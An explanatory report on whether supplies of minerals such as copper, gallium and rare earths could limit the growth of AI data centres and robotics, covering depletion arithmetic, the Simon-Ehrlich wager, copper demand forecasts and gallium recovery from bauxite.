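# Resource limits on the growth of AI and robotics: minerals, geopolitics and space mining

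## What it would take for materials to stall AI and robots

Artificial intelligence runs on chips, which are installed in servers and housed in data centres (large buildings with their own power supply and cooling). Robots also need motors, batteries and sensors. All of this equipment requires mined and refined materials. The US Geological Survey's *Key Minerals in Data Centers Infographic* (2025) lists the main minerals used in data centres. Circuit boards need copper, tin, silver and tantalum. Chips need silicon, gallium and germanium. The heat sinks that cool the servers need aluminium or copper, and magnets and data storage need rare earths, a group of seventeen chemically similar metals. The United States imports all of the gallium, germanium and tantalum it uses, and nearly half of the copper.

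A lack of such materials could stop the growth of AI and robotics, or it could only make that growth slower and more expensive. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons warned that Britain's coal would run out, and later experts predicted that oil, gold and copper would run out too, often within a couple of decades. Crawford's *Predictions of resource scarcity have a fundamental flaw* collects many of these warnings, and their record is poor. But nearly all of them were about running out of a material in the ground, and supplies can also fail for reasons that have little to do with geology.

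### Four ways to run short

Mining statistics distinguish resources from reserves, two terms that outsiders tend to confuse. USGS (2026) defines a resource as a concentration of material in the Earth's crust that miners could extract at a profit now or potentially later. A reserve is the part they could extract at a profit at the time of the estimate. The difference can be large. *Copper* (Flanagan, 2026) puts world copper reserves at 980 million tonnes and identified resources at 1.5 billion tonnes, with another 3.5 billion tonnes expected in undiscovered deposits. Mines produced about 23 million tonnes of copper in 2025.

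Exhaustion means that a mineral has run out and no more can be obtained at any price. The World Resources Institute, an environmental research organisation, thinks this is unlikely for the minerals used in the energy transition, many of which AI hardware also needs. According to its *Critical Minerals Explained*, the world probably has enough of these minerals, but today's reserves of copper, nickel and cobalt will likely fall short until exploration, better technology and investment add to them.

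That takes time, so the flow can grow too slowly even when the stock is ample. Yarlagadda, Zagoruichyk and colleagues, in *Critical mineral resource availability and lead times may constrain multi-decadal supplies*, assume about 17 years from the discovery of a copper or lithium deposit to the first output, and almost 19 for nickel. Their optimistic case assumes 12 to 14 years. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, expects existing and announced copper projects to fall about 25% short of demand in 2035, an improvement on the 30% in its previous outlook. Such gaps are less alarming than they look, because they measure how much mining nobody has committed to yet. Many supply projections leave out early-stage projects and undeveloped deposits, as Yarlagadda and colleagues point out, so projected supply tends to flatten or decline while projected demand rises.

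The flow problem is worse for by-product metals, which producers obtain only while mining or refining another material. Gallium comes mainly from aluminium and zinc production, and germanium from zinc and coal. A higher gallium price may lead a refinery to recover gallium it used to discard, but hardly anyone will make more aluminium just to get more gallium.

Supply can also depend on processing steps that few countries can perform. Ore may come from many places while nearly all of the refined material comes from one. China refines over 90% of the world's gallium, graphite and manganese, according to the IEA. Its share of rare-earth refining was 85% in 2025, down from over 90% two years earlier, according to the agency's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026). The IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* found that refining projects outside the leading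 countries face capital costs 20% to over 150% higher and operating costs 50% higher. Builders must also buy specialised machines from a handful of suppliers, then spend a long time tuning the process until the product is pure enough for chips or magnets.

A government with the refineries can deliberately exploit that concentration by banning exports or requiring a licence for them, as China did with rare earths in April 2025. The IEA reports that some carmakers then cut output or suspended it for a time. Deliberate denial differs from a flood or an accident at the same plant because the supplier does not want to restore deliveries, can single out particular customers, and may refuse any price. The IEA measures exposure with a test it calls N-1, which removes the largest supplier and calculates how much of the remaining demand the others could meet. Its *Outlook for key minerals* puts that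 share at 35–40% for graphite and rare earths in 2035.

### Substitution, recycling and the difference between a delay and a halt

Buyers can get around some shortages by substitution, which means replacing the scarce material or redesigning the product to use less of it. Flanagan lists these substitutes for copper: aluminium in power cables and electrical equipment, optical fibre in telecommunications, and plastics in pipes. But the IEA counts chromium in stainless steel and germanium in high-performance fibre optics among the uses with few alternatives.

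Recycling already provides about 30% of American copper supply, mostly from factory offcuts that never reached a customer. In 2025 recyclers recovered about 760,000 tonnes of copper from this manufacturing waste and 160,000 tonnes from discarded products.

Fast growth also limits how much demand recycling can meet. Suppose demand grows at a rate $g$ and each product lasts $L$ years. The products discarded this year were bought $L$ years ago, when demand was lower, so even perfect recycling can supply only a fraction $e^{-gL}$ of today's demand. For equipment that lasts 20 years, that fraction is 55% at 3% growth and 5% at 15% growth. For equipment that lasts five years, it is 47% at 15% growth. Recycling can therefore supply much of the metal a steady economy needs, but an industry that keeps growing fast needs mostly new metal.

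In the strict sense, materials would stall AI and robots only if the number of working chips and robots stopped growing for good, whatever buyers would pay. A delay postpones the same growth, and a cost increase lets it continue with less equipment per dollar. Expensive materials mostly raise costs, because they make up so little of the final price. The IEA calculates that tripling rare-earth prices would add 0.1% to the cost of a car, and that tripling battery-mineral prices would add 5% to the price of electric vehicles and storage systems.

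The same cars show that a small cost share protects a buyer from price rises but not from a cutoff in supply. Rare earths account for less than 1% of a car's value, yet factories stopped when the magnets did not come. A buyer who could easily pay triple still can't build a motor if nobody will sell the magnets. The price of a material is therefore a worse guide to whether its absence would hurt than how many months of normal use the buyer holds in storage and how long a replacement supply would take.

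A delay matters more when the thing delayed is growing quickly. If a fleet of robots would otherwise double every year, a five-year pause leaves it at 1/32 of the size it would have reached. If the fleet would double only every ten years, the same pause leaves it about 30% smaller.

### How long a stock lasts when use keeps growing

The arithmetic of exhaustion is short. Let $C$ be the amount the world uses per year now, $R$ the stock in the ground, and $g$ the rate at which use grows, compounded continuously. Use at time $t$ is $Ce^{gt}$, and the stock is gone at the time $T$ when total use since the start equals $R$:

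$$\int_0^T Ce^{gt}\,dt = \frac{C}{g}\left(e^{gT}-1\right) = R$$

Solving for $T$ gives

$$T = \frac{1}{g}\ln\left(1+\frac{gR}{C}\right)$$

$R$ and $C$ matter only through their ratio, $R/C$, the number of years the stock would last if use stayed flat. Take a stock worth 40 years of current use. At 3% growth, $gR/C$ is 1.2, and $T = \ln(2.2)/0.03$, or about 26 years. At 15% growth, $T = \ln(7)/0.15$, or about 13 years. Copper is close to this example, since its reserves of 980 million tonnes would last about 43 years at 23 million tonnes a year.

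| Stock | Years at constant use | Years at 3% growth | Years at 15% growth | Years if use doubles annually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 years of current use | 40 | 26 | 13 | 5 |
| Copper reserves | 43 | 27 | 13 | 5 |
| All copper resources, found and expected | 217 | 67 | 23 | 7 |
| 400 years of current use | 400 | 85 | 27 | 8 |

In the bottom row, ten times the stock lasts only about 27 years instead of 13 at 15% growth. This is because a stock's lifetime grows roughly with the logarithm of its size. At 15% growth, use doubles in less than five years, so a tenfold larger stock allows at most a little over three more doublings. The date the stock runs out therefore depends mostly on the growth rate, and less than one would guess on whether the crust holds two or five times as much copper as geologists believe.

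That growth rate is for the whole world's use of the material, and nobody forecasts 15% for copper. The IEA expects copper demand to rise by about 7 million tonnes by 2040, which is under 2% a year. The right-hand columns only become relevant if AI and robots come to account for most of the demand for a metal and then keep growing.

### Why reserves are not a countdown

The formula treats $R$ as fixed, but estimates of the world's copper have risen over time. In 1970 geologists put world reserves at about 280 million tonnes. Miners have since extracted about 712 million tonnes, two and a half times that amount, and reserves now stand at 980 million. Estimates of all copper resources, including undiscovered ones, also rose. The 1970 estimate was 1.6 billion tonnes, less than a third of the newer one once past production is counted in both.

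USGS calls reserves mining companies' "working inventory". Drilling is expensive, and a company with several decades of ore on its books has little reason to pay to prove it has more. When demand or the price rises, companies drill further, and rock that was too poor to mine becomes ore. Better machinery has the same effect. Crawford notes that copper ores contained 12% metal or more in the eighteenth century and less than 1% by the end of the twentieth. Producing a tonne of copper now takes about 16 times as much rock as in 1900, yet the price has stayed mostly flat because extraction became about 16 times more efficient.

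The depletion time is a warning about what would happen if knowledge and prices stood still, not a forecast. But it does set a pace that discovery has to match. If use grows 15% a year, a stock that would last 40 years at today's rate lasts only 13, while a new copper mine takes around 17 years to develop after discovery. Earlier depletion forecasts proved wrong because changes in knowledge and prices increased supply, but that increase depends on people finding, financing and building mines. With 15% growth, they would have to do so much faster than they ever have.

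### *The Limits to Growth* and Simon's wager

The most famous table of depletion times appeared in *The Limits to Growth* (1972). Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote the book for the Club of Rome, an international group worried about the planet's long-term problems. They linked population, food, resources, industrial output and pollution in a computer model called World3, and concluded that the Earth probably could not support the growth rates of the time much beyond 2100.

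*The Limits to Growth* estimated how long each material in its table would last at constant use, at growing use, and at growing use with five times the known reserves. The figures were 420, 95 and 154 years for chromium, and 31, 20 and 50 years for petroleum. The formula above reproduces all of them from the book's growth rates, 2.6% for chromium and 3.9% for petroleum.

The petroleum row in *The limits to growth* recorded what people knew about oil reserves at the time, as the French engineer Jean-Marc Jancovici points out in a review of the book. He adds that an oil company with 40 years of reserves is not predicting the end of oil. Readers took the row as a prediction that oil would be gone by the end of the century, and many still unfairly hold it against the book. *The limits to growth* did predict that most of the important materials would be extremely costly in a hundred years, which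 nobody can check before 2072.

Crawford, who founded an institute that promotes technological progress, makes the better objection that World3 had no term for continuing technical advance. The team represented technology through one-time changes to quantities such as crop yields or pollution per unit of output, so in each run growth eventually cancelled out the improvement. Crawford grants that infinite growth on a finite planet is impossible but holds that the true limits are too far off to affect any decision today. His evidence on metals is weaker than his confidence suggests. He cites deposits of iron, copper, aluminium, nickel and lithium that would last almost 100 years or more at current rates of use. But a 100-year stock would last 46 years if use grew 3% a year, and under 19 if it grew 15%, so his whole case depends on people finding more.

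The economist Julian Simon argued that scarcity raises prices, which leads people to find more, use less and invent replacements. In 1980 he challenged the biologist Paul Ehrlich, author of *The Population Bomb*, to bet against this by naming any raw materials and any future date. *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) recounts the terms. Ehrlich and his colleagues chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and bought $200 of each on paper on 29 September 1980. Ten years later, Simon would pay the difference if the basket's price had risen after inflation, and Ehrlich would pay if it had fallen. World population grew by more than 800 million over the decade, yet all five metals fell in price, with tin going from $8.72 to $3.88 a pound. Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07, as the $1,000 basket had lost more than half its real value.

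Simon would often have lost the bet with other dates. Litowitz and colleagues cite the asset manager Jeremy Grantham, who found that a bet from 1980 to 2011 would have gone against Simon on four of the five metals. Econlib's *A Longer Term Simon Ehrlich Bet* reports that the data scientist Hannah Ritchie compared prices decade by decade and found that each man would have won in some decades. She also found that real prices in 2022 were not much different from those in 1900. Kirchner's *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*, which uses data without tungsten, finds that copper and chromium cost more in real terms in 2024 than in 1980, while nickel and tin did not. *Better lucky than good* treats the bet as a short sale, in which Simon sold Ehrlich's five metals and hoped to buy them back cheaper. Seen that way, the result depended on the choice of metals, the amounts and the dates.

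The ten years covered by Simon and Ehrlich's bet were too short to settle their argument. A century of data is better evidence, and it favours Simon on the main point, because world use of these metals grew enormously without a comparable rise in their combined real prices. It supports his view that the metals would not run out and, over long periods, that production could keep up with demand. The bet did not test whether a refiner would refuse to sell, which could make a metal unobtainable for six months even if its average price over the decade was low.

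Litowitz and colleagues suspect that AI may be the case where the pessimists' calculations finally prove right, because mines take much longer to develop than GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing: "A copper mine takes two decades; a GPU generation takes two years." This argument is about how fast materials can be supplied, and it holds only if AI is a large buyer of them.

### How much of world demand AI would take

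Data centres' share of mineral demand is small at present. In 2025 the IEA estimated the materials that data-centre growth would require in 2030 as a share of world demand in 2024. The Oregon Group's *AI data centers to drive 2% of global copper demand by 2030* reports the results as 2% for copper (512,000 tonnes), 2% for silicon (75,000 tonnes), 3% for rare earths and 11% for gallium. The Oregon Group researches mining investments and its staff may hold positions in the commodities it covers, but its gallium figure is close to the one in the IEA's own *Energy and AI* (2025), which projects data-centre demand of up to 10% of current supply. Litowitz and colleagues, who draw on Goldman Sachs, give a higher estimate for copper of 1.1 million tonnes in 2030, or roughly 4% of world demand.

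Given these shares, AI is very unlikely to exhaust any material by 2030. Later years are less certain, since a 2% share would equal the whole of 2024 demand after fewer than six doublings, and gallium's 11% after just over three. The 2% share would take about 28 years to reach that level at 15% annual growth, but less than six if it doubled every year. The estimates cover only data centres, so a large population of robots would add to this demand.

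The best-known study of physical limits on AI, which predates these figures, left minerals out. In 2024 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, asked whether the computation used in the largest training runs (the long calculations that produce models) could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. It examined electric power, chip manufacturing, the supply of training data, and latency, the unavoidable delay between steps of a calculation. It concluded that runs of $2\times10^{29}$ arithmetic operations would probably be feasible by 2030. That is about 10,000 times its estimate for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Power would probably be the first constraint, followed by chips. The bottlenecks in chip supply were advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit, and the production of high-bandwidth memory.

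The omission was reasonable for a study that looked six years ahead, because AI used such a small share of most metals. The IEA's work also supports it for this decade, estimating that grid constraints could delay around 20% of the data-centre capacity planned for 2030. But Epoch AI based its estimates partly on chipmakers' expansion plans and electricity suppliers' forecasts. Those companies assume they will get the copper, gallium and other inputs they need, so a shortage could lower the limits on both power and chips.

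## Copper for data centres and power grids

Copper, which AI needs for data centres and power grids, is a bulk metal that many countries produce. S&P Global's *Copper in the Age of AI* (2026) puts Chile's mine output in 2025 at 5.6 million tonnes, nearly a quarter of the world total, followed by the Democratic Republic of the Congo with 3.3 million and Peru with 2.7 million. Economists measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which adds up the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares and reaches 10,000 when one supplier has the whole market. Copper mining has an HHI of about 1,000 to 1,100 when each country is counted as one supplier. Smelting, which turns concentrated ore into metal, is more concentrated. China has 12 of the world's 29 million tonnes of smelting capacity, and that share alone adds about 1,700 points to smelting's HHI.

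A Chinese ban on copper exports would hurt, but most of the world's smelters would keep running. The bigger worry is that mines and grids may not expand as fast as data centres.

### Where the copper goes

Electricity arrives at a large data centre at high voltage. Transformers lower the voltage, and cables and busbars (solid metal bars that carry heavy currents) take the power to the racks, the cabinets that hold the servers. All of this equipment relies on copper, because it conducts electricity better than any other metal except silver. A 2,500 kVA transformer, which can supply at most 2.5 megawatts, can contain more than a tonne of copper.

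Cooling systems also use copper, in the windings of pump motors and the coils of heat exchangers, according to the commodity research firm CRU. These parts need to be larger when there is more heat to remove, and the heat is rising fast. A rack of traditional servers draws 5 to 15 kilowatts, according to S&P Global, while a rack of AI servers can draw 100 to 1,000 kilowatts.

Operators also install spare equipment so that one failure doesn't stop the computers, which increases the amount of copper they need. S&P Global estimates that Chinese AI training centres, which often have two of everything, average 47 tonnes of copper per megawatt, compared with 39 tonnes for training centres elsewhere and 32 for ordinary company data centres. Cryptocurrency miners, who can tolerate an outage, use 21.

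Still more copper lies outside the building, in the grid. Amoah, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Mineral demand from AI data centers*, estimated how much. Their model, from the Payne Institute at the Colorado School of Mines, covers 20 materials from 2025 to 2035. Metal Radar's *Critical mineral demand from AI data centers* describes the method. The model divides data centres into new ones for training AI, new ones for inference (running finished models for users) and the older stock from before 2025. It then breaks each type down into components, and gives every component a material intensity in kilograms per megawatt, or per megawatt-hour for storage such as batteries. In outline, a model of this kind computes

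$$D_m(t)=\sum_a\sum_c P_a(t)\,s_{a,c}(t)\,k_{c,m}$$

where $D_m(t)$ is the demand for material $m$ in year $t$. $P_a(t)$ is the capacity of type $a$ that needs equipment that year, $s_{a,c}(t)$ is the extent to which it uses component $c$, and $k_{c,m}$ is the mass of the material in that component per megawatt. The middle term changes over time, so the model can follow a switch to another battery chemistry or a shift from training to inference.

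Copper makes up about 82 to 83% of the total mass in the results, and transmission and distribution grids take 64% of that copper, so grid copper alone is a little over half of the total. Chips account for very little of the mass, but they could still face supply risks, because Amoah and colleagues find that the main risks lie in processing particular mineral forms, not in raw tonnage.

The 64% figure is open to dispute. It implies that a data centre's full copper demand is about 2.8 times what the site contains. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie gives a multiple of three to four for aluminium and copper together, in a release carried by Press Portal's *Report Finds Grid Upgrades Drive Three to Four Times More Aluminium and* (2026). S&P Global's multiple is much lower. Of the 2.5 million tonnes of copper it expects data centres to need in 2040, it attributes 0.5 million to grid lines and 0.5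 million to wind and solar power. Its multiple is lower partly because most data centres connect directly to high-voltage transmission lines, which contain more aluminium than copper.

Part of this disagreement is about how much of the copper in shared equipment to attribute to AI. A new substation may serve a data centre, a suburb and a factory. S&P Global divides the copper in proportion to electricity use. A utility that built the substation only because of the data centre could reasonably attribute all the copper to AI.

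### What 100 gigawatts would need

Most forecasts depend on copper intensity, the tonnes of copper per megawatt of capacity. Litowitz and colleagues give a range of 27 to 66 tonnes, but the two figures measure different things. The lower figure comes from a data centre that Microsoft built in Chicago, where industry observers estimated a total of 2,177 tonnes in 2009, as Fastmarkets reports. The higher figure comes from the equipment maker Schneider Electric and covers a longer life cycle, including refits, according to Tom's Hardware's *Why copper markets are feeling the pinch*.

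Other estimates are lower. Some analysts estimate 10 to 15 tonnes for traditional data centres and 25 to 30 for AI centres. Wood Mackenzie's *Data centres, copper and the power paradox* gives about 20. Analysts at Macquarie made the lowest estimate, 4.2 tonnes, in 2024, partly because fibre optics were replacing copper data cables. S&P Global (2024) compared that with estimates from J.P. Morgan and Bloomberg Intelligence, which were roughly five to ten times as high.

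ITPro's *AI's future rests on copper* reports that the property company JLL expects nearly 100 gigawatts of new data centres between 2026 and 2030. At 27 tonnes of copper per megawatt, 100 gigawatts would need 2.7 million tonnes, or 540,000 tonnes a year for five years. That is about 2% of the 28 million tonnes the world used in 2025.

| Assumption | Tonnes per MW | Total for 100 GW (million tonnes) | Per year (million tonnes) | Share of 2025 world demand |
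|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macquarie's low estimate | 4.2 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.3% |
| Wood Mackenzie's estimate | 20 | 2.0 | 0.40 | 1.4% |
| Microsoft's Chicago centre | 27 | 2.7 | 0.54 | 1.9% |
| AI training centre outside China | 39 | 3.9 | 0.78 | 2.8% |
| Life cycle with refits | 66 | 6.6 | 1.32 | 4.7% |
| Chicago centre plus grid at 64% | 75 | 7.5 | 1.50 | 5.4% |

The 66-tonne row overstates demand before 2030 because many of the refits would come later. The last row, which adds grid copper in the Payne proportions, is a better upper estimate, but it still overstates the extra demand. By S&P Global's count, the world added about 20 gigawatts of data centres in 2025, so adding 100 gigawatts over five years would continue that pace and use roughly as much copper each year as in 2025.

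### Why the forecasts differ threefold

The IEA's figure of 512,000 tonnes for 2030 looks hard to reconcile with S&P Global's, which is already 1.1 million tonnes for 2025. For 2030, S&P Global expects 1.8 million tonnes, more than three times the IEA's figure.

Differences in copper use per megawatt and in what each estimate includes seem to explain most of the gap. S&P Global expects about 28 gigawatts of new capacity in 2030. If the IEA assumes similar growth, its 512,000 tonnes come to about 18 tonnes per megawatt, close to Wood Mackenzie's estimate. S&P Global uses 36 to 39 tonnes per megawatt for large data centres, which allows for spare equipment, so the same capacity needs slightly over a million tonnes. The remaining 0.7 to 0.8 million tonnes would be for power plants and grid connections, which S&P Global includes, while the IEA figure, as The Oregon Group presents it, covers only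 growth in data-centre capacity. S&P Global also assumes that electricity will always be available when somebody wants to build.

Two other forecasts are nearer the IEA's. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, expects AI's copper demand to average about 400,000 tonnes a year over the next decade, peaking at 572,000 in 2028 and totalling more than 4.3 million by 2035, as reported in *AI Expansion Could Push Copper Shortfall to 6Mt* (Duran, 2025). A World Economic Forum (2025) report also gives 4.3 million tonnes as the amount of copper that data centres and nearby power infrastructure could account for "by 2035", which could be misread as a yearly amount ten times too high. The mining company BHP expects demand to rise from around half a million tonnes a year to six times as much by 2050 (*Why AI tools and data centres are driving copper demand*, 2025).

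Data centres will therefore use between half a million and two million tonnes of copper in 2030. The lower figure seems safer for the buildings alone, and the higher one for the buildings plus the power infrastructure they need to operate.

### The predicted shortfall

S&P Global expects world copper demand to rise from 28 million tonnes in 2025 to 42 million in 2040. Mine output would reach 27 million tonnes in 2030, then fall to 22 million by 2040 as old mines decline, even with an allowance for uncertain projects. Recycling of discarded products would grow from 4 to 10 million tonnes. That leaves a gap of 10 million tonnes in 2040, nearly a quarter of demand. ITPro wrongly describes this as the current annual shortfall. The market was close to balance in 2025. Wood Mackenzie's forecast for that year, cited in Tom's Hardware's *AI data center buildout pushes copper toward shortages analysts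 warn*, was a deficit of 304,000 tonnes, about 1% of demand.

BloombergNEF forecasts a deficit of 6 million tonnes in 2035, similar in size to the IEA's 25% shortfall. Forecasts of demand differ, though. The IEA expects demand to grow by 7 million tonnes by 2040, half of S&P Global's 14 million. If S&P Global is right about supply and the IEA about demand, the gap in 2040 shrinks from 10 million tonnes to about 3 million. Fifteen companies and groups supported S&P Global's study, nearly all of them miners or metal traders, along with Google. S&P Global takes sole responsibility for its conclusions, but a forecast of scarcity suits most of the sponsors, and the IEA's lower demand figure deserves at least as much weight.

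AI causes little of the gap in either case. Data centres account for 10% of the demand growth in S&P Global's forecast. Electric vehicles, renewable power and grids account for half, and older uses such as construction and air conditioning for another 36%. If data centres used no more copper in 2040 than in 2025, the gap would still be about 8.6 million tonnes.

Such a gap would raise the price of copper, and many new mines need a higher price to be worth building. S&P Global calculates that at the average 2025 price of $9,500 a tonne, only about 60% of the planned capacity in new projects would earn a 15% return. By December 2025 the price had reached $11,500. If it stayed there or kept rising, many of the remaining projects would become worthwhile, but they would not produce copper soon.

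### Slower mines and poorer ore

According to S&P Global, a copper deposit takes about 17 years to go from discovery to first output. Exploration, studies, permits and lawsuits take up about 12 of those years, followed by 2.6 years to reach a decision to build and 2.3 years of construction. The total has risen from about 13 years for mines that opened in the late 2000s to 18 for those that opened in the early 2020s. These averages leave out projects with no expected start date, so they understate the wait for a typical deposit.

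Still, supply can respond in less than 17 years. Expanding existing mines would provide 48% of the new supply in S&P Global's list of projects. Companies have also explored many deposits that they have not developed, and once they have permits, the remaining work takes about five years. Faster permits would therefore help more than faster construction. The United States and Argentina have changed their rules to speed up or attract mining projects, but too recently to have affected production.

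The ore is also getting poorer. South American mines processed ore containing about 1.3% copper in 2000 and about 0.7% in 2024. At those grades, ignoring processing losses, a tonne of copper requires about 77 and 143 tonnes of ore respectively. Miners also have to move more waste rock to reach the ore. Worldwide, they moved 1.47 tonnes of waste per tonne of ore in 2021 and an estimated 1.80 tonnes in 2025.

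Over the twentieth century, better machinery made up for a much larger decline in ore grades. But costs at the most expensive mines, which set a floor under the copper price, rose 37% between 2019 and 2025. General inflation explains part of that rise, and six years is too short a period to show that the long-term pattern has ended. Still, machinery would have to improve quickly to bring the cost of copper back down.

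New finds have also become rare. Large deposits discovered in the 2010s hold about 120 million tonnes of copper, less than a third of the previous decade's total. Exploration budgets in 2025 were half their 2012 level. Some recent finds will turn out larger once companies finish drilling them, and since 2005 miners have added about 400 million tonnes of reserves and resources, largely around mines they already operate. Expanding around existing mines is cheaper and quicker than starting afresh, but it can't replace new discoveries forever.

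### Designing the copper out

The columnist Andy Home argues in *AI may not be the demand booster copper bulls expect* that the forecasts could be too high because companies deliver less computing capacity than they announce, and because engineers keep redesigning data centres to use less copper per megawatt.

Electrical power is voltage times current, $P = VI$, so the redesigned power systems use a higher voltage to deliver the same power with less current. This also reduces the heat lost in a wire, which grows with the square of the current. A one-megawatt rack draws about 18,500 amperes at 54 volts but only 1,250 at 800 volts. At the same current per square millimetre, the 800-volt conductors need about a fifteenth as much copper. The saving applies only to the wiring that carries the higher voltage. Transformers, pump motors and heat exchangers need about as much copper as before, and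 if racks keep drawing more power, some of the saving will only prevent cables from becoming impractically thick.

Data cables offer a smaller saving. S&P Global expects the move to fibre optics between racks to remove 4 to 5 tonnes of copper per megawatt from a total of 30 to 40, or roughly an eighth. Wood Mackenzie expects savings like these to eventually outweigh the growth in computing. It forecasts that the use of copper and aluminium inside data centres will grow 8 to 10% a year into the early 2030s, then level off and decline by 2 to 3% a year. The Northern Miner's *The metals AI data centres need most aren't inside them* reports that Wood Mackenzie expects computing demand to keep rising throughout. If this forecast is right, AI's copper use will not follow a long exponential curve. But the decline depends partly on design improvements that AI itself is supposed to provide, and nobody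 has yet seen them at this scale.

Aluminium, the main substitute for copper, has about 60% of its conductivity. An aluminium cable therefore needs about 1.7 times the cross-sectional area to carry the same power, though it weighs only half as much. Inside a crowded server hall the extra bulk obstructs cooling air, and S&P Global describes copper there as "non-negotiable". Outdoors the bulk matters less, and most overhead power lines already use aluminium, though copper is still preferred for underground lines.

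S&P Global thinks buyers have already made most of the feasible substitutions. This may underestimate how much more substitution a long period of high prices would cause, especially in grids. If Amoah and colleagues are right that grids take 64% of AI's copper, most of that copper is used where aluminium could most easily replace it. Utilities could string more lines overhead and choose aluminium windings for smaller transformers. These changes would take up some space and reduce efficiency somewhat, and objections to overhead lines could delay construction, but grids could still supply power reliably.

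### A peak without running out

In 2019, Harald Sverdrup and Anna Hulda Olafsdottir looked further ahead with WORLD6, a computer model that links mining, prices and recycling. According to the summary of their paper in IceSDC's *Abstract overview*, the model projects that the world's copper supply will peak between 2030 and 2045, and the total amount of copper in use will peak in 2050. In the model, prices rise considerably as demand grows and ore quality falls, which leads to more recycling. The higher prices also limit demand to what the supply can meet, so there is no physical scarcity.

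The WORLD6 peak includes recycled copper and allows for the market's response, whereas S&P Global's 2030 peak covers only mined copper and would come later with more investment. The WORLD6 result also predates the AI boom, so it includes little of the demand that data centres now add. That demand would push prices up further, but it is hard to guess how far it would move the peak, since higher prices also fund more mining and recycling.

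If total copper supply stops growing, AI can still grow because data-centre builders can afford to outbid other users. S&P Global describes a 230-megawatt training centre that costs $3 billion and contains about 10,000 tonnes of copper. At $11,500 a tonne, the copper costs nearly $115 million, or 4% of the total. Doubling the copper price would add only another 4% to the centre's cost. Makers of air conditioners, cars and household wiring have thinner margins to absorb such an increase, so they would switch to aluminium or plastic first.

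This argument is weakest on the grid, because AI companies depend on grid equipment that others buy. Charles Cooper of Wood Mackenzie says that the largest data-centre companies are outbidding grid suppliers for transformers. A company that does so can still face delays if the utility it outbid can't finish the line to its site. The World Economic Forum describes finished data halls that stand idle for months until grid-connection equipment arrives. A copper shortage would lengthen such delays, although transformers can also run short when metal is plentiful, because there are too few factories and skilled workers.

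Outbidding other buyers can secure enough copper for AI only while AI uses a small share of the supply. If data-centre demand grew 15% a year from S&P Global's 1.1 million tonnes in 2025, it would reach about 9 million tonnes in 2040 instead of the forecast 2.5 million. Humanoid robots could add to that, at 4 to 8 kilograms of copper each. If 250 to 500 million were in operation by 2040, as several banks expect, building new ones would take 0.4 to 0.8 million tonnes a year. The highest public forecast, 10 billion robots, would take 16.5 million tonnes a year. Together with the faster data-centre growth, that would be about 25 million tonnes a year, more than all the world's mines produce today, and miners would have to supply it in less time than an average new mine takes to open.

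## Gallium, a by-product metal refined almost wholly in China

The world uses only about 1,000 tonnes of gallium a year. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured how concentrated each stage of the AI supply chain is. China produces 99% of the world's gallium, which gives gallium production a Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) of 9,804, where a single supplier would score 10,000. The calculation treats China's eleven gallium plants as one supplier, which is reasonable because none of them can export gallium without the government's permission.

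### Power supplies and lasers

AI processors consist mainly of silicon. Gallium goes into components around them, usually combined with nitrogen or arsenic.

Gallium nitride transistors are useful in power supplies, which change one voltage into another by switching current on and off many thousands of times a second. The transistors that do this switching lose some energy as heat. According to *Beyond Rare Earths*, a brief from the Washington research institute CSIS, gallium nitride transistors work at higher voltages and temperatures than silicon ones and lose less energy. A rack supplied at 800 volts needs several of these conversions because a processor runs at about one volt.

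Gallium arsenide can produce light, which silicon does very poorly. In an optical link, a laser diode turns electrical signals into flashes of infrared light, a glass fibre carries them, and a photodetector turns them back into electricity. Manufacturers make both the laser diode and the photodetector from gallium arsenide, among other materials. Replacing copper data cables with fibre therefore requires more lasers.

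About 61% of the world's gallium goes into semiconductors, according to S&P Global's *Gallium Market Report* (2026). Another 36% is used in permanent magnets, including those in robots' motors, because a little gallium helps magnets stay strong when hot.

### From bauxite to metal

Most gallium comes from bauxite, the main aluminium ore, which contains about 50 grams of gallium per tonne. In the Bayer process, refineries dissolve crushed bauxite in hot caustic soda, crystallise alumina (aluminium oxide) out of the solution, and reuse the liquid on the next batch. Some gallium dissolves each time and stays in the liquid, so its concentration builds up over many cycles.

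The liquid typically contains 30 to 80 parts per million of gallium, according to the Payne Institute's *Strategic Intervention to Rebuild Semiconductor Minerals Capacity in the West* (2026), and extraction starts to pay at about 80 to 100. Chinese producers pass the liquid through a resin that binds the gallium, then wash the metal off the resin. A second refining stage removes the impurities that would spoil a chip. The Payne Institute estimates a refinery's potential gallium output $G$ from its alumina output $A$:

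$$G = A \times 2.5 \times (50\times10^{-6}) \times 0.70 \times 0.30$$

Making a tonne of alumina takes 2.5 tonnes of bauxite, which contains 50 parts per million of gallium. About 70% of that gallium dissolves, and the extraction equipment recovers 30% of the dissolved gallium. A refinery that makes a million tonnes of alumina a year could therefore produce about 26 tonnes of gallium, or 21% of the gallium in its bauxite.

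Most refineries recover no gallium because they lack the equipment. *Global and Regional Gallium Recycling Potential and Opportunities* (2025) traced the metal from 2000 to 2019 and found that the bauxite mined in those years contained about 240,000 tonnes of gallium, of which only 1.74% reached the market.

### Plenty of ore, little recovery

The most pessimistic forecast for gallium comes from *Gallium* (Sverdrup and Haraldsson, 2025), which used WORLD7, a system-dynamics model in the same series as the one that projected the copper peak. The paper estimates that gallium-bearing ores contain 14.7 million tonnes of the metal and that production in 2023 was about 450 tonnes. At that rate, the gallium would last more than 30,000 years.

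Very little of this gallium is available with today's methods. Sverdrup and Haraldsson consider only 610,000 tonnes extractable, about 4% of the total. They calculate that present technology could recover at most 1,374 of the roughly 51,000 tonnes that pass through host-metal refineries each year. They estimate overall yields of 7 to 15% and a sustainable long-run supply of about 300 tonnes a year. In their simulations, "soft" scarcity begins after 2028 and physical scarcity around 2060, though better extraction and recycling might delay physical scarcity until 2100.

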